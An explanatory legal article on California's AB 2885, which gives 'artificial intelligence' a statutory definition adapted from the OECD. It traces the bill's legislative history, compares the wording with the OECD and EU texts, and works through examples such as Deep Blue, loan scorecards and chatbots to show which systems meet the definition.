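# California's AB 2885 and its legal definition of artificial intelligence

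## Why California wrote a definition and what the law changed

Assembly Bill 2885 (AB 2885) is a 2024 California law that first defined "artificial intelligence" in the state's codes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024. It defines AI as any engineered or machine-based system, with more or less autonomy, that can work out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment, for explicit or implicit goals. The definition is adapted from one by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries.

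AB 2885 gives the term "artificial intelligence" a single meaning in five existing sections of three California codes, on subjects as different as social media reports and warehouse subsidies. It contains no licensing scheme and no penalties for AI companies. Its wider influence comes through other statutes that use its definition.

### The missing definition

By early 2024, eight sections of the California codes used the phrase "artificial intelligence" without defining it. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them in *Understanding AI* (2024), a background paper for legislators. The Legislature had faced a similar problem in 2022, when a series of social media bills led it to codify a single definition of "social media platform". *Understanding AI* proposed doing the same for AI before "a jumble of inconsistent definitions" could spread through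 the codes.

Committee staff worried more about pending bills than about the eight existing sections. The fullest official account of the problem is *AB 2885 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the staff analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 16 April 2024. Staff counted 63 bills and resolutions containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 2023–24 session, up from 13 in the session before, and warned of "63 competing definitions" in California law. Their own list does not support that number, since it names 12 bills that defined the term and 25 that used it without defining it.

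The 12 definitions also varied less than the warning implies. Eight described a system pursuing "human-defined objectives", the phrase used in the OECD's 2019 text and in federal law, though some added further conditions. Two, including the one in Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, followed the OECD's 2023 text. The remaining two defined AI by its imitation of human intelligence. So the risk was real but overstated. There were perhaps three families of definition, with small differences within each that a court might have to take seriously. A larger group of bills would have left the definition to the courts. Bauer-Kahan had a stake in this, since her own AB 2930 was among the eight that used the older wording.

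She argued for the bill on the grounds that definitions written one bill at a time would "inevitably conflict", and that the gaps between them could stifle innovation or leave Californians unprotected. Companies would not know which rules covered their products, and the rules might differ within a single market.

### The February hearing and the three criteria

On 27 February 2024 the privacy committee held its first informational hearing on AI since 2018 and devoted one panel to defining the term. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, opened with a primer on machine learning and a comparison of existing definitions. She said the federal definition covered only objectives set by humans, while a later one from the National Institute of Standards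 and Technology had dropped the word "human". She also advised legislators against writing laws for one type of AI, and thought attention to generative systems (those that produce text, images and the like) was distracting them from simpler tools already in wide use.

Two officials then testified on the definition. Ashkan Soltani, executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, said his agency's draft regulations closely followed the OECD's revised wording. Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's senior envoy for digital affairs in the United States, said the EU had also based its AI Act's definition on the OECD's, and urged California to use the 2023 version rather than the 2019 one. Bauer-Kahan, who was chairing, concluded that there "seems to be consensus around moving towards the OECD definition".

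That consensus was narrower than it sounds, because both witnesses on the panel came from bodies that had already adopted a version of the OECD text, and nobody on it spoke for the federal wording. The hearing still seems to have influenced AB 2885. Bauer-Kahan's earlier bills had used the 2019 definition, but just over three weeks after the hearing, AB 2885 carried language based on the 2023 one.

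The background paper had offered legislators three criteria for judging a definition:

- It should be neutral between technologies and able to cover new ones, because nobody can tell whether the systems now drawing attention will remain the important ones.
- It should be neither too wide nor too narrow. Staff gave the example of an email program that suggests the end of a sentence. The program may use AI, but that alone need not bring it under AI legislation.
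- It should be consistent with other bodies of law, since courts and agencies often interpret a term by looking at its use elsewhere.

The first and third of these point towards the OECD text. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because a definition broad enough to cover future technology will also cover a lot of harmless software. The committee analysis addressed this by treating AB 2885's single broad definition as "a starting point", with each later bill adding language to narrow its own scope. Whether the definition is too broad therefore depends on how carefully the Legislature drafts the laws that use it.

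### From a one-sentence bill to the enacted text

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2885 as a placeholder on 15 February 2024, twelve days before the hearing. The introduced text is a single sentence declaring only that the Legislature intends to define "artificial intelligence" (LegiPlex, *California Assembly Bill AB2885 Introduced / Bill*, 2024).

The bill's first real definition of artificial intelligence came on 21 March and applied only to a section of the Government Code on deepfakes. That version, in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2885 Amended / Bill* (2024), would also have given the state more time for a report on deepfakes and kept the section in effect for another year. On 1 April Bauer-Kahan widened the bill to the other statutes that used the term. The privacy committee then added the words about a system's level of autonomy.

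The final law covered five of the eight sections on the February list, and the other three still had no definition of their own. Bauer-Kahan left out an Education Code section that praises a federal brain research programme and mentions AI in passing, because nothing in it depends on what AI means. The bill also covered the state's plastic packaging law, under which recycling plans may include AI and robotics for sorting waste, until a Senate amendment removed it on 21 August. The Assembly's analysis of the change, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2885* (2024), called those references "unnecessary".

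No legislator voted against the bill. It passed the privacy committee 11–0 on 16 April and the Assembly 71–0 on 16 May, on the consent calendar, a list for uncontested bills. The Senate passed it on 30 August, by 39–0 according to the bill's official history and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or by 40–0 according to the Assembly's last analysis, which names forty senators. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 76–0 on 31 August. The bill became Chapter 843 of the Statutes of 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025 (Williams, 2024; Digital Policy Alert).

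The bill drew hardly any notice outside the Legislature. The committee had no registered support or opposition on file in April, and Senate staff had received none by 21 August. The Assembly's appropriations staff expected only "minor and absorbable" costs, partly because AI was just one factor in a report or plan under several of the affected statutes. A company with doubts about the definition had little reason to fight it until a law with real obligations relied on it, so the lack of opposition doesn't show that industry approved of the wording.

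### The five amended sections

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) reproduces, amends these sections:

| Section | What the surrounding law does | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Professions Code 22675 | Requires social media companies to send the Attorney General a report on their terms of service twice a year | The report must separate content flagged or acted on by AI software from content handled by employees, moderators, outside partners or users |
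| Education Code 75002 | Governs the California Online Community College | The college's research unit is to build student support with tools that include data science, machine learning and AI |
| Government Code 11546.45.5 | Requires the Department of Technology to inventory high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies | AI is one of four techniques from which such a system may derive |
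| Government Code 11547.5 | Directs the Secretary of Government Operations to study deepfakes and draw up a plan | A "deepfake" is content that AI has generated or manipulated |
| Government Code 53083.1 | Requires local agencies to publish details of subsidies of $100,000 or more to warehouse distribution centres | Yearly reports must give net job losses due to automation, AI or other technologies, if known |

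Section 11546.45.5 defines artificial intelligence and, separately, "automated decision system". The latter term covers computation whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision and materially affects people. A system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as on someone's housing, credit or treatment in the criminal justice system.

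The new definition changes very little in most of these sections. An automated decision system may derive from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics as well as from AI, so a tool that fell outside the definition of AI would usually belong in the inventory anyway. The warehouse reports also cover "other technologies", and the college's research unit may use almost any technology. Only two sections depend on how AI is defined. A social media company has to decide which of its moderation tools are AI to fill in its report, and a fake video counts as a deepfake in Section 11547.5 only if AI was used in making it.

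### How far the definition reaches

Section 11546.45.5 defines AI "for purposes of this section". The other four sections in AB 2885 refer to it by number. Two of them apply the definition more broadly, the Business and Professions Code section to a whole chapter and the Education Code section to a whole part. AB 2885 does not extend the definition any further.

A California statute that uses the words "artificial intelligence" takes on AB 2885's definition only if it refers to Section 11546.45.5 or repeats the wording. Otherwise, a court could still look to AB 2885 for guidance, as the third of the background paper's criteria allows for, but the law doesn't require it to. Summaries of the law often suggest a broader reach. The Senate's floor analysis described a "uniform definition" for California law, and Williams described the term as defined for California law generally. That may be a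 fair account of what the sponsors hoped for.

AB 2885 also imposes no duty on the people who build AI. Its text can mislead because a California bill that amends a section reprints the whole section, including existing obligations. AGORA's summary, for example, describes the law as ordering the inventory of automated decision systems. That order dates from AB 302, a 2023 law, and its deadline of 1 September 2024 had passed before Newsom signed AB 2885. All the duties in the five sections existed already, and they fall mainly on public bodies, with social media companies the main private exception. Any obligations for a developer whose product meets the definition come from other laws that use the term.

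### Two expiry dates

The deepfake section, Section 11547.5, was due to lapse on 1 January 2025, the day AB 2885 took effect, unless another statute enacted before then extended or deleted that date. The March version of the bill would have moved the repeal to 2026 and the deadline for the deepfake report from 1 October 2024 to 31 January 2025, but the enacted text restored the original dates. The report was therefore due three days after the signing. Unless a separate bill kept the section in force in 2024, the new definition never had any effect there. In that case, it could affect only one of the two sections in which the meaning of AI mattered most, the one on social media.

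The definition in Section 11546.45.5 has no expiry date, although committee staff described the section in their analysis as "set to expire in 2029" and suggested that the Legislature move the definition somewhere more permanent or change the end date. An expiry would leave the other sections, and every later law that borrows the definition by reference, referring to a definition that no longer existed. Under the enacted section, only the Department of Technology's duty to send the Legislature a yearly report on its inventory ends on 1 January 2029. The inventory requirement itself has no end date. The enacted text prevails over the staff analysis, so the definition stays in force until the Legislature repeals or amends it.

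The staff's advice to move the definition still has some merit. Other laws depend on the definition, but it sits in a section about state agencies' software. A future Legislature that rewrites or abolishes the inventory in that section will have to remember that the definition is there too.

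## The wording compared with the OECD and EU definitions

Most of the words in California's definition come from the OECD, which has defined an "AI system" twice. The 2019 version, reprinted in the privacy committee's background paper, described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD removed the reference to humans and added that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", the wording now in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It made the change partly to clarify that the definition covers generative AI.

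According to the OECD, its digital policy committee approved a draft of this revision on 16 October 2023 and its Council adopted the new definition on 8 November. Both California committee papers wrongly date the revision to July 2023, and Gerard de Graaf, the EU envoy, told the February hearing that it had happened "last summer". The mistake has no legal effect, because staff worked from the right wording. The OECD revised other parts of the Recommendation in May 2024 but did not change the definition.

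The EU reworked the 2023 text for Article 3(1) of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives the full wording. The table compares the EU wording with the OECD definition and with California's enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it.

| Element | California | OECD (2023) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | "Artificial intelligence" | "AI system" | "AI system" |
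| Kind of system | Changed: "engineered or machine-based" | "Machine-based" | "Machine-based" |
| Autonomy | Changed: the system "varies in its level of autonomy" | Separate sentence: different systems vary | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | Separate sentence: different systems vary | Optional: the system "may exhibit" it |
| Objectives | "Explicit or implicit" | Same | Same |
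| Inference | Changed: the system "can" infer | The system "infers" | The system "infers" |
| Examples of outputs | Absent | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same four |
| Effect | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same | Same |

### "Engineered or machine-based"

Committee staff traced the words "engineered or" to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which used them in its January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had credited the phrase to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but the agency's draft used only "machine-based".

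Staff defended the addition in their analysis of the bill as a way to keep the definition technology-neutral. They cited organoid intelligence, a young field that tries to compute with living tissue instead of silicon. Without the addition, a company that built AI this way might argue that its product wasn't a machine.

Bauer-Kahan had asked de Graaf about organoids in February. According to the CalMatters transcript, he replied that a law like the AI Act should not try to look so far ahead, because it is a product safety law and such laws deal with products that are on or close to the market. The EU had chosen not to regulate what might come in 10 or 15 years, partly because companies need to know where they stand now. He thought "machine-based" could in principle cover new kinds of hardware, and said the EU could confirm this later in guidance. Ashkan Soltani of the privacy agency mostly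 agreed. He had worked on computation with squid neurons in the 1990s and had yet to see anything like it deployed. He said that if it became widespread, his agency would reinterpret or expand its definition.

The European Commission has since issued that guidance, which counts quantum computers as machine-based, and also "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". California and the EU therefore now reach the same result on living tissue, California by statute and the EU only through a non-binding interpretation.

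De Graaf's concern about certainty still applies to "engineered", the word California added. Because the definition says "engineered or machine-based", an engineered system need not be a machine. A gene-edited mouse is arguably an engineered system, and it can infer things from what it sees and smells. Staff said the phrase would exclude "naturally-occurring biological organisms" but did not address modified ones. A court would probably not call the mouse artificial intelligence, but it would have to rely more on common sense than on the text.

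### "Varies in its level of autonomy"

The autonomy clause is the most weakly drafted part of California's definition. The OECD deals with autonomy in a separate sentence: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." That sentence describes AI systems as a group, some of which need more human involvement than others, and doesn't set a test for any individual system.

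The EU made autonomy a requirement by moving it into the main sentence of its definition. The European Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition, which a system meets if it has "some reasonable degree of independence" in its actions.

California's clause came from the privacy committee, which wanted the bill to be "fully in line with commonly accepted international definitions". Unlike the OECD and EU definitions, however, the clause describes a single system that varies in "its" level of autonomy. Read literally, this means that each system's own level of autonomy must vary.

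Read literally, the definition covers only systems whose own level of autonomy varies. It would include a car whose owner can switch between driver assistance and full self-driving, but not a car with no steering wheel that always drives itself. It would also exclude an image classifier that runs in exactly the same way every time. A manufacturer could take its product outside the definition by removing the controls that let a person step in.

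A court would probably reject that reading because the legislative record weighs against it. Committee staff listed "various levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" among the components of a good definition and explained that AI exists at various levels of complexity "but should nonetheless be covered". De Graaf also compared systems at the hearing, giving the example that a Waymo car in San Francisco is more autonomous than a Tesla. But courts usually start with the words of a statute, and these words are fairly clear. A company facing penalties under a law that borrows the definition would have a reason to argue for that reading.

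If a court did reject the literal reading, it would still have to decide whether the clause is merely descriptive, as in the OECD text, or requires some independence from people, as in the EU definition. This choice should rarely matter, because a system that meets the inference test will nearly always have some autonomy. The European Commission says inference and autonomy "go hand in hand". In its view, a system that depends on a person for every input still has some independence if it produces the output by itself.

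### "Explicit or implicit objectives"

All three definitions refer to "explicit or implicit objectives", whereas the federal definition and the 2024 bills that shared its wording refer to "human-defined objectives".

De Graaf used another self-driving car example to explain the difference. A programmer tells the car to obey San Francisco's traffic rules, which is an explicit objective. Once on the road, the car may also come to optimise its driving for fuel efficiency or passenger comfort, although nobody programmed it to. He called this an implicit objective, and thought a definition limited to human-defined objectives would not cover it.

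The example explains the term well but is weaker evidence that the federal definition is too narrow. De Graaf's car still has the traffic rules as a human-defined objective, so it would meet the federal definition whatever else it learned to pursue. The federal wording is a problem only if nobody can trace the relevant objectives to a person. This is easier to argue about systems trained on large amounts of data, since the European Commission accepts that implicit objectives may arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. A developer might say that nobody defined the goals its chatbot seems to follow, and a regulator might answer that the developer defined the goal of the training. California's wording makes this dispute unnecessary. NIST had also avoided it by referring to "a given set of objectives".

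The federal definition, which the background paper quotes in full, differs from California's in two further ways. The outputs it lists are predictions, recommendations and decisions, but not content, so a program that writes stories fits it awkwardly. It also lists steps that California's definition does not: AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

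When California switched to the 2023 text, it dropped a limit on objectives but added a requirement that a system infer how to produce its outputs. Several of the 2024 bills had copied only the first sentence of the older definition, which doesn't mention inference. De Graaf recommended the 2023 text partly because the inference requirement "raises the threshold somewhat" and keeps some automated decision tools out.

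### "Can infer", and the difference between a model and a system

An earlier version of AB 2885 followed the OECD in covering a system that "infers". The committee's amendment changed this to a system that "can" infer, so the definition covers a system with that capacity even when it isn't using it. The practical difference from EU law is small, because recital 12 in the AI Act's introductory text also refers to a "capability to infer".

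California staff explained inference as "model inference", in which a trained model turns an input into an output. The European Commission reads "infers how to" more broadly, to include the development stage, when the system derives a model from data or works from knowledge that experts have encoded. This difference affects how the two definitions treat older, rule-based software.

California's definition also inherits the OECD's ambiguity about what a "system" is. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work, and that the OECD's revisions had "compounded rather than resolved conceptual ambiguities". Its main criticism is that the boundary between an AI model and an AI system is unclear. For today's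 neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs.

On that view, a downloadable file of model parameters is not an AI system, because it receives no input and generates no output until somebody runs it with other software. The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, but AB 2885 has only one term, "artificial intelligence", and defines it as a system. A developer that publishes model files and leaves others to build products with them could therefore argue that it has not released artificial intelligence in the statutory sense. The counterargument would be that a trained model is itself an engineered system that can infer, even if it needs a computer to do so. The committee papers do not settle the question.

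### The words California left out

California's definition doesn't mention adaptiveness, a system's capacity to change its behaviour once it is in use. The omission makes no difference to which systems it covers. In the EU text a system "may exhibit adaptiveness", and when Bauer-Kahan asked de Graaf whether this meant "may or may not", he agreed. When she asked why the EU had included it, he said that many current systems, such as voice assistants and recommender systems, do adapt, and that an incomplete definition might miss them. His answer isn't very convincing, because a definition that doesn't mention adaptiveness covers systems whether or not they adapt. The European Commission has since confirmed that adaptiveness is not a decisive condition.

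The OECD and EU texts also give four examples of outputs: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. California's definition gives none. If anything, this makes it slightly broader, because nobody can argue that an unusual output is excluded for being unlike the examples. It also makes the definition somewhat less clear about generative AI. The OECD had added "content" to its list specifically to show that its definition includes systems that produce text or images. California's definition says only "outputs", but that should be enough, since a paragraph of text is plainly an output. The state's privacy agency explicitly named large language models in its draft, and Soltani told the hearing that his agency wanted to be "abundantly clear" for businesses.

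All three definitions require outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", but this excludes very little. Committee staff said the requirement left out an AI "that floats in a vacuum", affecting nothing around it. Few people would build such a system, and even a recommendation on a screen changes a virtual environment.

California also avoided the word "designed", which the background paper had identified as the main difference between the EU and OECD texts. The OECD had used the word in 2019 and dropped it in 2023. Bauer-Kahan suggested to de Graaf that "designed to operate" with autonomy covered fewer systems than simply operating with it. De Graaf called the difference linguistic and said a recital made clear that the designer's intentions didn't matter. However, the passages of recital 12 that the European Commission relies on in its guidelines contain no such statement.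 The guidelines also explain autonomy partly by what a system "is designed with the capability" to do. Bauer-Kahan's concern was therefore reasonable. It doesn't arise under AB 2885, because whether a system counts as AI doesn't depend on how much autonomy its makers planned for it.

### Official help with the meaning

Companies in the EU have much more official guidance on the meaning of autonomy, adaptiveness and inference than companies in California. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act explains these terms and distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and from systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". AB 2885 has no equivalent exclusion.

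The Commission's guidelines then go through the definition element by element. The European Commission (2025) published a first version in February 2025, when the definition began to apply. In April, the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) reported that the guidelines had been approved but not yet formally adopted. They were adopted on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission promised to update them as new questions and uses arise.

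The guidelines predate *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The amendment appears to have left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but mentions no new definition of an AI system. According to another guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, and the definition had applied for well over a year. The exact wording can be confirmed in the amended Act.

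The OECD published an explanatory memorandum on its new definition on 5 March 2024. The definition sets out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation (OECD, 2024). Neither the Recommendation nor the memorandum is binding law, but the memorandum is the closest thing to an official commentary on the wording California borrowed.

The only interpretive material on AB 2885 itself is the legislative record, mainly the background paper, the hearing transcript and the committee analysis. The law doesn't instruct any agency to interpret the definition. A California court could also look at the foreign material, since committee staff wrote that borrowing an established definition would help "normalize the meaning of AI across global jurisdictions".

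The dates affect how much weight to give each document. The OECD memorandum appeared about two weeks before AB 2885 first contained a definition of AI, so legislators could have known of it. The AI Act, including recital 12, entered into force on 1 August 2024, before the final votes on the bill. The Commission's guidelines came out after the California law took effect, so they can't show what California's legislators meant in 2024, though they may persuade a court that a particular reading is sensible.

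## Deciding whether a system meets the definition

A system counts as artificial intelligence under the California Government Code's *Section 11546.45.5* (2024) if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is it engineered or machine-based?
2. Does it receive input?
3. Does it serve an explicit or implicit objective?
4. Can it infer from the input how to generate its output?
5. Can the output influence a physical or virtual environment?
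6. Does it have some autonomy?

The wording on autonomy is a paraphrase, based on the assumption that a court would not read the clause literally, as covering only systems whose own level of autonomy varies.

Most software meets nearly all of these criteria. A payroll program runs on a machine, takes in hours worked, has the objective of paying people the right amount, and changes their bank balances. It works by itself once somebody starts it. It fails only the criterion about inference.

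The requirement that a system have an objective excludes very little, because an objective can be implicit in a simple rule. *What is AI?*, an explanatory OECD post that does not speak officially for the organisation, gives the example of a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." The rule serves the goal of avoiding accidents, even though nobody programmed that goal into the system. The autonomy requirement excludes little more. The European Commission reads it as ruling out only systems that people operate entirely by hand.

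In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Jonas Schuett objected that existing definitions of AI were vague and covered many systems that don't need regulation, such as game-playing programs. He thought lawmakers should target particular techniques, uses and capabilities instead. He wrote this soon after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the OECD added inference to its definition. That addition narrows the definition, but most hard cases now depend on the word "infer", which AB 2885 doesn't define.

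### What "infer" could mean

On the widest reading, "inference" means getting from an input to an output. Even a calculator does that, so the word would exclude nothing. The committee analysis clearly uses it more narrowly, since it says that inference "fundamentally separates AI from non-AI computer functions".

Their own explanation, that a trained model turns inputs into outputs, was much narrower. Gerard de Graaf, the EU envoy, had explained inference in much the same way at the February hearing. According to the CalMatters transcript, his example was a system that has learned from medical images and can judge whether a new picture shows melanoma.

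The European Commission's reading lies between these two, because it also covers systems that reason from knowledge people have written down. The Commission gives the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which needed no training data. Their developers encoded the knowledge of a range of doctors so that the program could draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

The words "how to" make the training-based explanation slightly awkward, because a finished model that no longer changes applies a method it already has instead of working out how to generate each output. The Commission and the OECD post deal with this by also counting inference during the building phase. The post also treats training data as a kind of input, along with the rules and code that people supply during development. A trained model therefore meets the definition whether the inference happens during training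 or in use, and the serious disagreement is about systems that people build by hand.

### The Deep Blue problem

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a good test of that disagreement. The background paper for the hearing, by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, classed it as "symbolic AI", which the paper described as following explicitly programmed rules without learning from training data or adapting. Seven weeks later, the same committee's analysis of AB 2885 explained inference in terms of training. If the definition requires training, it excludes Deep Blue, which the committee's staff had classed as AI.

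The European Commission's guidelines on the EU definition could be read as either including or excluding Deep Blue. They list deductive engines and search methods among the techniques that allow a system to infer, which seems to cover Deep Blue. But they also exclude "classical heuristics", and their example, a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm, also seems to describe Deep Blue. Such a program looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a formula written in advance, and picks the move that leads to the best score if its opponent always makes the strongest reply.

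The OECD post treats Deep Blue as an AI system. Its engineers gave it the rules of chess, which were enough for it to play legal moves but not good ones. The good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. This seems the best argument for including it, because its programmers had not written down which move to play in each position.

A California court should probably accept that argument. The statutory text doesn't mention training, and the background paper named expert systems and knowledge representation among the technologies the term covers. The committee analysis can also be read as describing how inference works in machine learning, and it doesn't rule out other kinds. The main objection is that plenty of ordinary software also searches for good answers. If Deep Blue is AI, a route planner or a school timetabling program may be too.

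A chess computer is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but the same problem could arise with software that applies hundreds of rules to decide who qualifies for a public benefit. One rough test is whether people specified the result for each situation, or gave the program knowledge and a goal and left it to find the result. There is a much stronger case that the second kind of program is inferring something.

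### What the EU guidelines exclude

The European Commission describes four kinds of software that may fall outside the EU definition:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions. Examples include a database search for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard that displays sales figures.
- Classical heuristics look for workable solutions by predefined rules, as in the minimax chess program.
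- Simple prediction systems do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.
- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation include machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather forecast or allocates bandwidth on a satellite.

Basic data processing is the easiest exclusion to apply in California, because such software doesn't infer anything. The exclusions for simple prediction and optimisation are harder to justify under AB 2885. The Commission concedes that some of the excluded systems can infer "in a narrow manner", and that simple prediction systems may technically rely on machine learning. It excludes them because of their limited abilities, and treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is only basic data processing. California's definition covers a system that "can" infer, with no minimum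 level of sophistication and no exception for old methods.

The guidelines are not always consistent either. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about the first version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no exhaustive list of systems is possible.

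A California court may find EU guidance persuasive but does not have to follow it. A general web search up to December 2026 found no court decision or agency guidance interpreting California's wording. The search did not cover case-law databases, which anyone with a real dispute should check.

### Two loan scorecards

Suppose a lender has two computer programs for scoring loan applications. Both use the same three criteria and approve anyone who scores at least 60. A manager chose the points for the first program by hand. The lender set the points for the second by running a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on 10,000 past loans to find out which facts best predicted repayment.

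| Criterion | Points set by the manager | Points fitted to past loans |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $60,000 | 30 | 22 |
| At least three years in the same job | 20 | 9 |
| No missed payments in two years | 40 | 48 |

An applicant who earns $45,000, has been in the same job for four years and has missed no payments scores 60 on the manager's card and gets the loan, but scores 57 on the fitted card and doesn't get it.

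Both programs are machine-based, take the applicant's details as input and serve the objective of lending to people who will repay. Their outputs can affect the lender's systems and the applicant's bank account. Both produce a score without anyone controlling the result by hand, which is enough autonomy under the European Commission's interpretation. The two programs differ only in whether they meet the definition's inference requirement.

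The manager's card does not infer how to score anyone, because the manager chose the factors and their weights, and the program only adds up the points. De Graaf also thought that credit scorecards with preset criteria were outside the EU definition, but mainly because they had no autonomy. That reason is hard to reconcile with the Commission's later reading of autonomy. Lack of inference is a safer reason, and it makes the answer fairly secure. The answer would be the same if the manager had studied the 10,000 loans before choosing the points, because the manager would have done the inferring.

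A scorecard whose points were derived from data by a statistical procedure probably meets California's definition of AI, though this is arguable. Deriving the points this way closely matches how the committee described training. In the background paper, staff listed credit scoring as a use of AI, and Brandie Nonnecke, who gave the introductory talk at the hearing, said that a lot of AI "is logistical and linear regression".

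The lender's best argument would come from the EU guidelines, which exclude systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* takes this to put linear regression itself outside the definition. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* supports a narrower reading, that the exclusion covers only systems that improve or speed up such methods. The fitted card would fall outside the definition on the first reading, but not clearly on the second.

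The lender could also argue that the finished card only does addition, and that separate software did the fitting. By that reasoning, most chatbots would also fall outside the definition, because a large language model's parameters are usually fixed by the time people use it, and the model then runs a long series of calculations.

Section 11546.45.5 lists machine learning, "statistical modeling" and "artificial intelligence" separately among the sources of an automated decision system. These categories plainly overlap, since machine learning is a form of AI, so the separate listing doesn't show that the lender's statistical model falls outside the definition of AI.

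Once in use, both programs add at most three numbers and compare the total with 60. An inspector who saw only the running software could not tell which one was AI. So a company that wants to show its scoring tool falls outside the definition needs a record of where the points came from.

### Sorting familiar systems

At the hearing, De Graaf gave several examples of software that the EU definition would or would not cover. He mentioned Netflix, Spotify and Waymo to explain adaptiveness and autonomy, but did not apply the whole definition to them. The table applies California's test to his examples and to a chatbot.

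| System | Is it AI? | Deciding point | How secure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet sum | No | It performs a fixed calculation | Secure |
| Dictionary spell checker | No | It compares words with a stored list | Secure |
| Medical triage by preset rules | Probably not | The rules already prescribe the treatment | Arguable |
| Melanoma image classifier | Yes | It learned from medical images | Secure |
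| Streaming recommender | Yes | It learns from people's viewing or listening | Secure if it uses a trained model |
| Large language model chatbot | Yes | It learned to predict text from examples | Secure |
| Robotaxi | Yes | It uses trained models to interpret the road and choose what to do | Secure unless a court reads the autonomy clause literally |

Whether a triage program meets the definition is debatable because a set of preset rules can gradually become an expert system. De Graaf described a program that uses a patient's age, medical history and the available resources to select a preprogrammed treatment. If the program instead combined many pieces of medical knowledge to reach a diagnosis that nobody had specified for those symptoms, it would resemble the expert systems that the European Commission counts as AI.

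The other answers depend on how the product works, whatever it is called. A spell checker that uses a trained language model to guess the intended word would pass the inference test. A streaming service's list of the week's most-watched films would fail it if the service only counted views. The Commission likewise excludes standard spreadsheet software only if it has no AI features.

### Automated decision systems are a separate category

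Section 11546.45.5 defines both artificial intelligence and "automated decision system", and the two are easy to confuse. An automated decision system is one whose output helps with or replaces a person's discretionary decision. Its definition expressly excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access tools, calculators, databases and datasets, while the definition of AI has no express exclusions.

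A product can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. The European Commission uses a spam filter that learned from labelled emails as a standard example of AI, but California law excludes spam filters from its definition of an automated decision system. A chatbot that writes bedtime stories is also AI, but it isn't an automated decision system because it doesn't help anyone make a discretionary decision. The fitted scorecard comes from statistical modelling and produces a score that helps decide who gets credit, so it can be an automated decision system even if a court finds that it isn't AI. The manager's card is probably neither, unless its points came from data analytics.

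The state's privacy agency used a third term, "automated decisionmaking technology", in its early-2024 draft rules, which the background paper reprints. The draft excluded spellcheckers, calculators and spreadsheets only if they did not make, replace or substantially facilitate a human decision. The rules would have covered a business that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss. AB 2885's definition has no such test, so using a spreadsheet formula for an important decision does not make it AI.

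### Being AI does not by itself create a duty

A clear yes to all six questions doesn't settle which law applies, or whether any does. De Graaf told the hearing that the EU effectively regulates only 10% or 15% of AI, because most of the AI Act's rules depend on how risky a use is. In California, which rules apply depends on the statute that uses the definition.

Section 22757.1 of the California Business and Professions Code repeats the state's definition of AI, but a "covered provider" under that section must make a generative system with a large public audience. A film recommender that only ranks existing films is AI under the section, but its maker is not a covered provider. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code uses the same definition but applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

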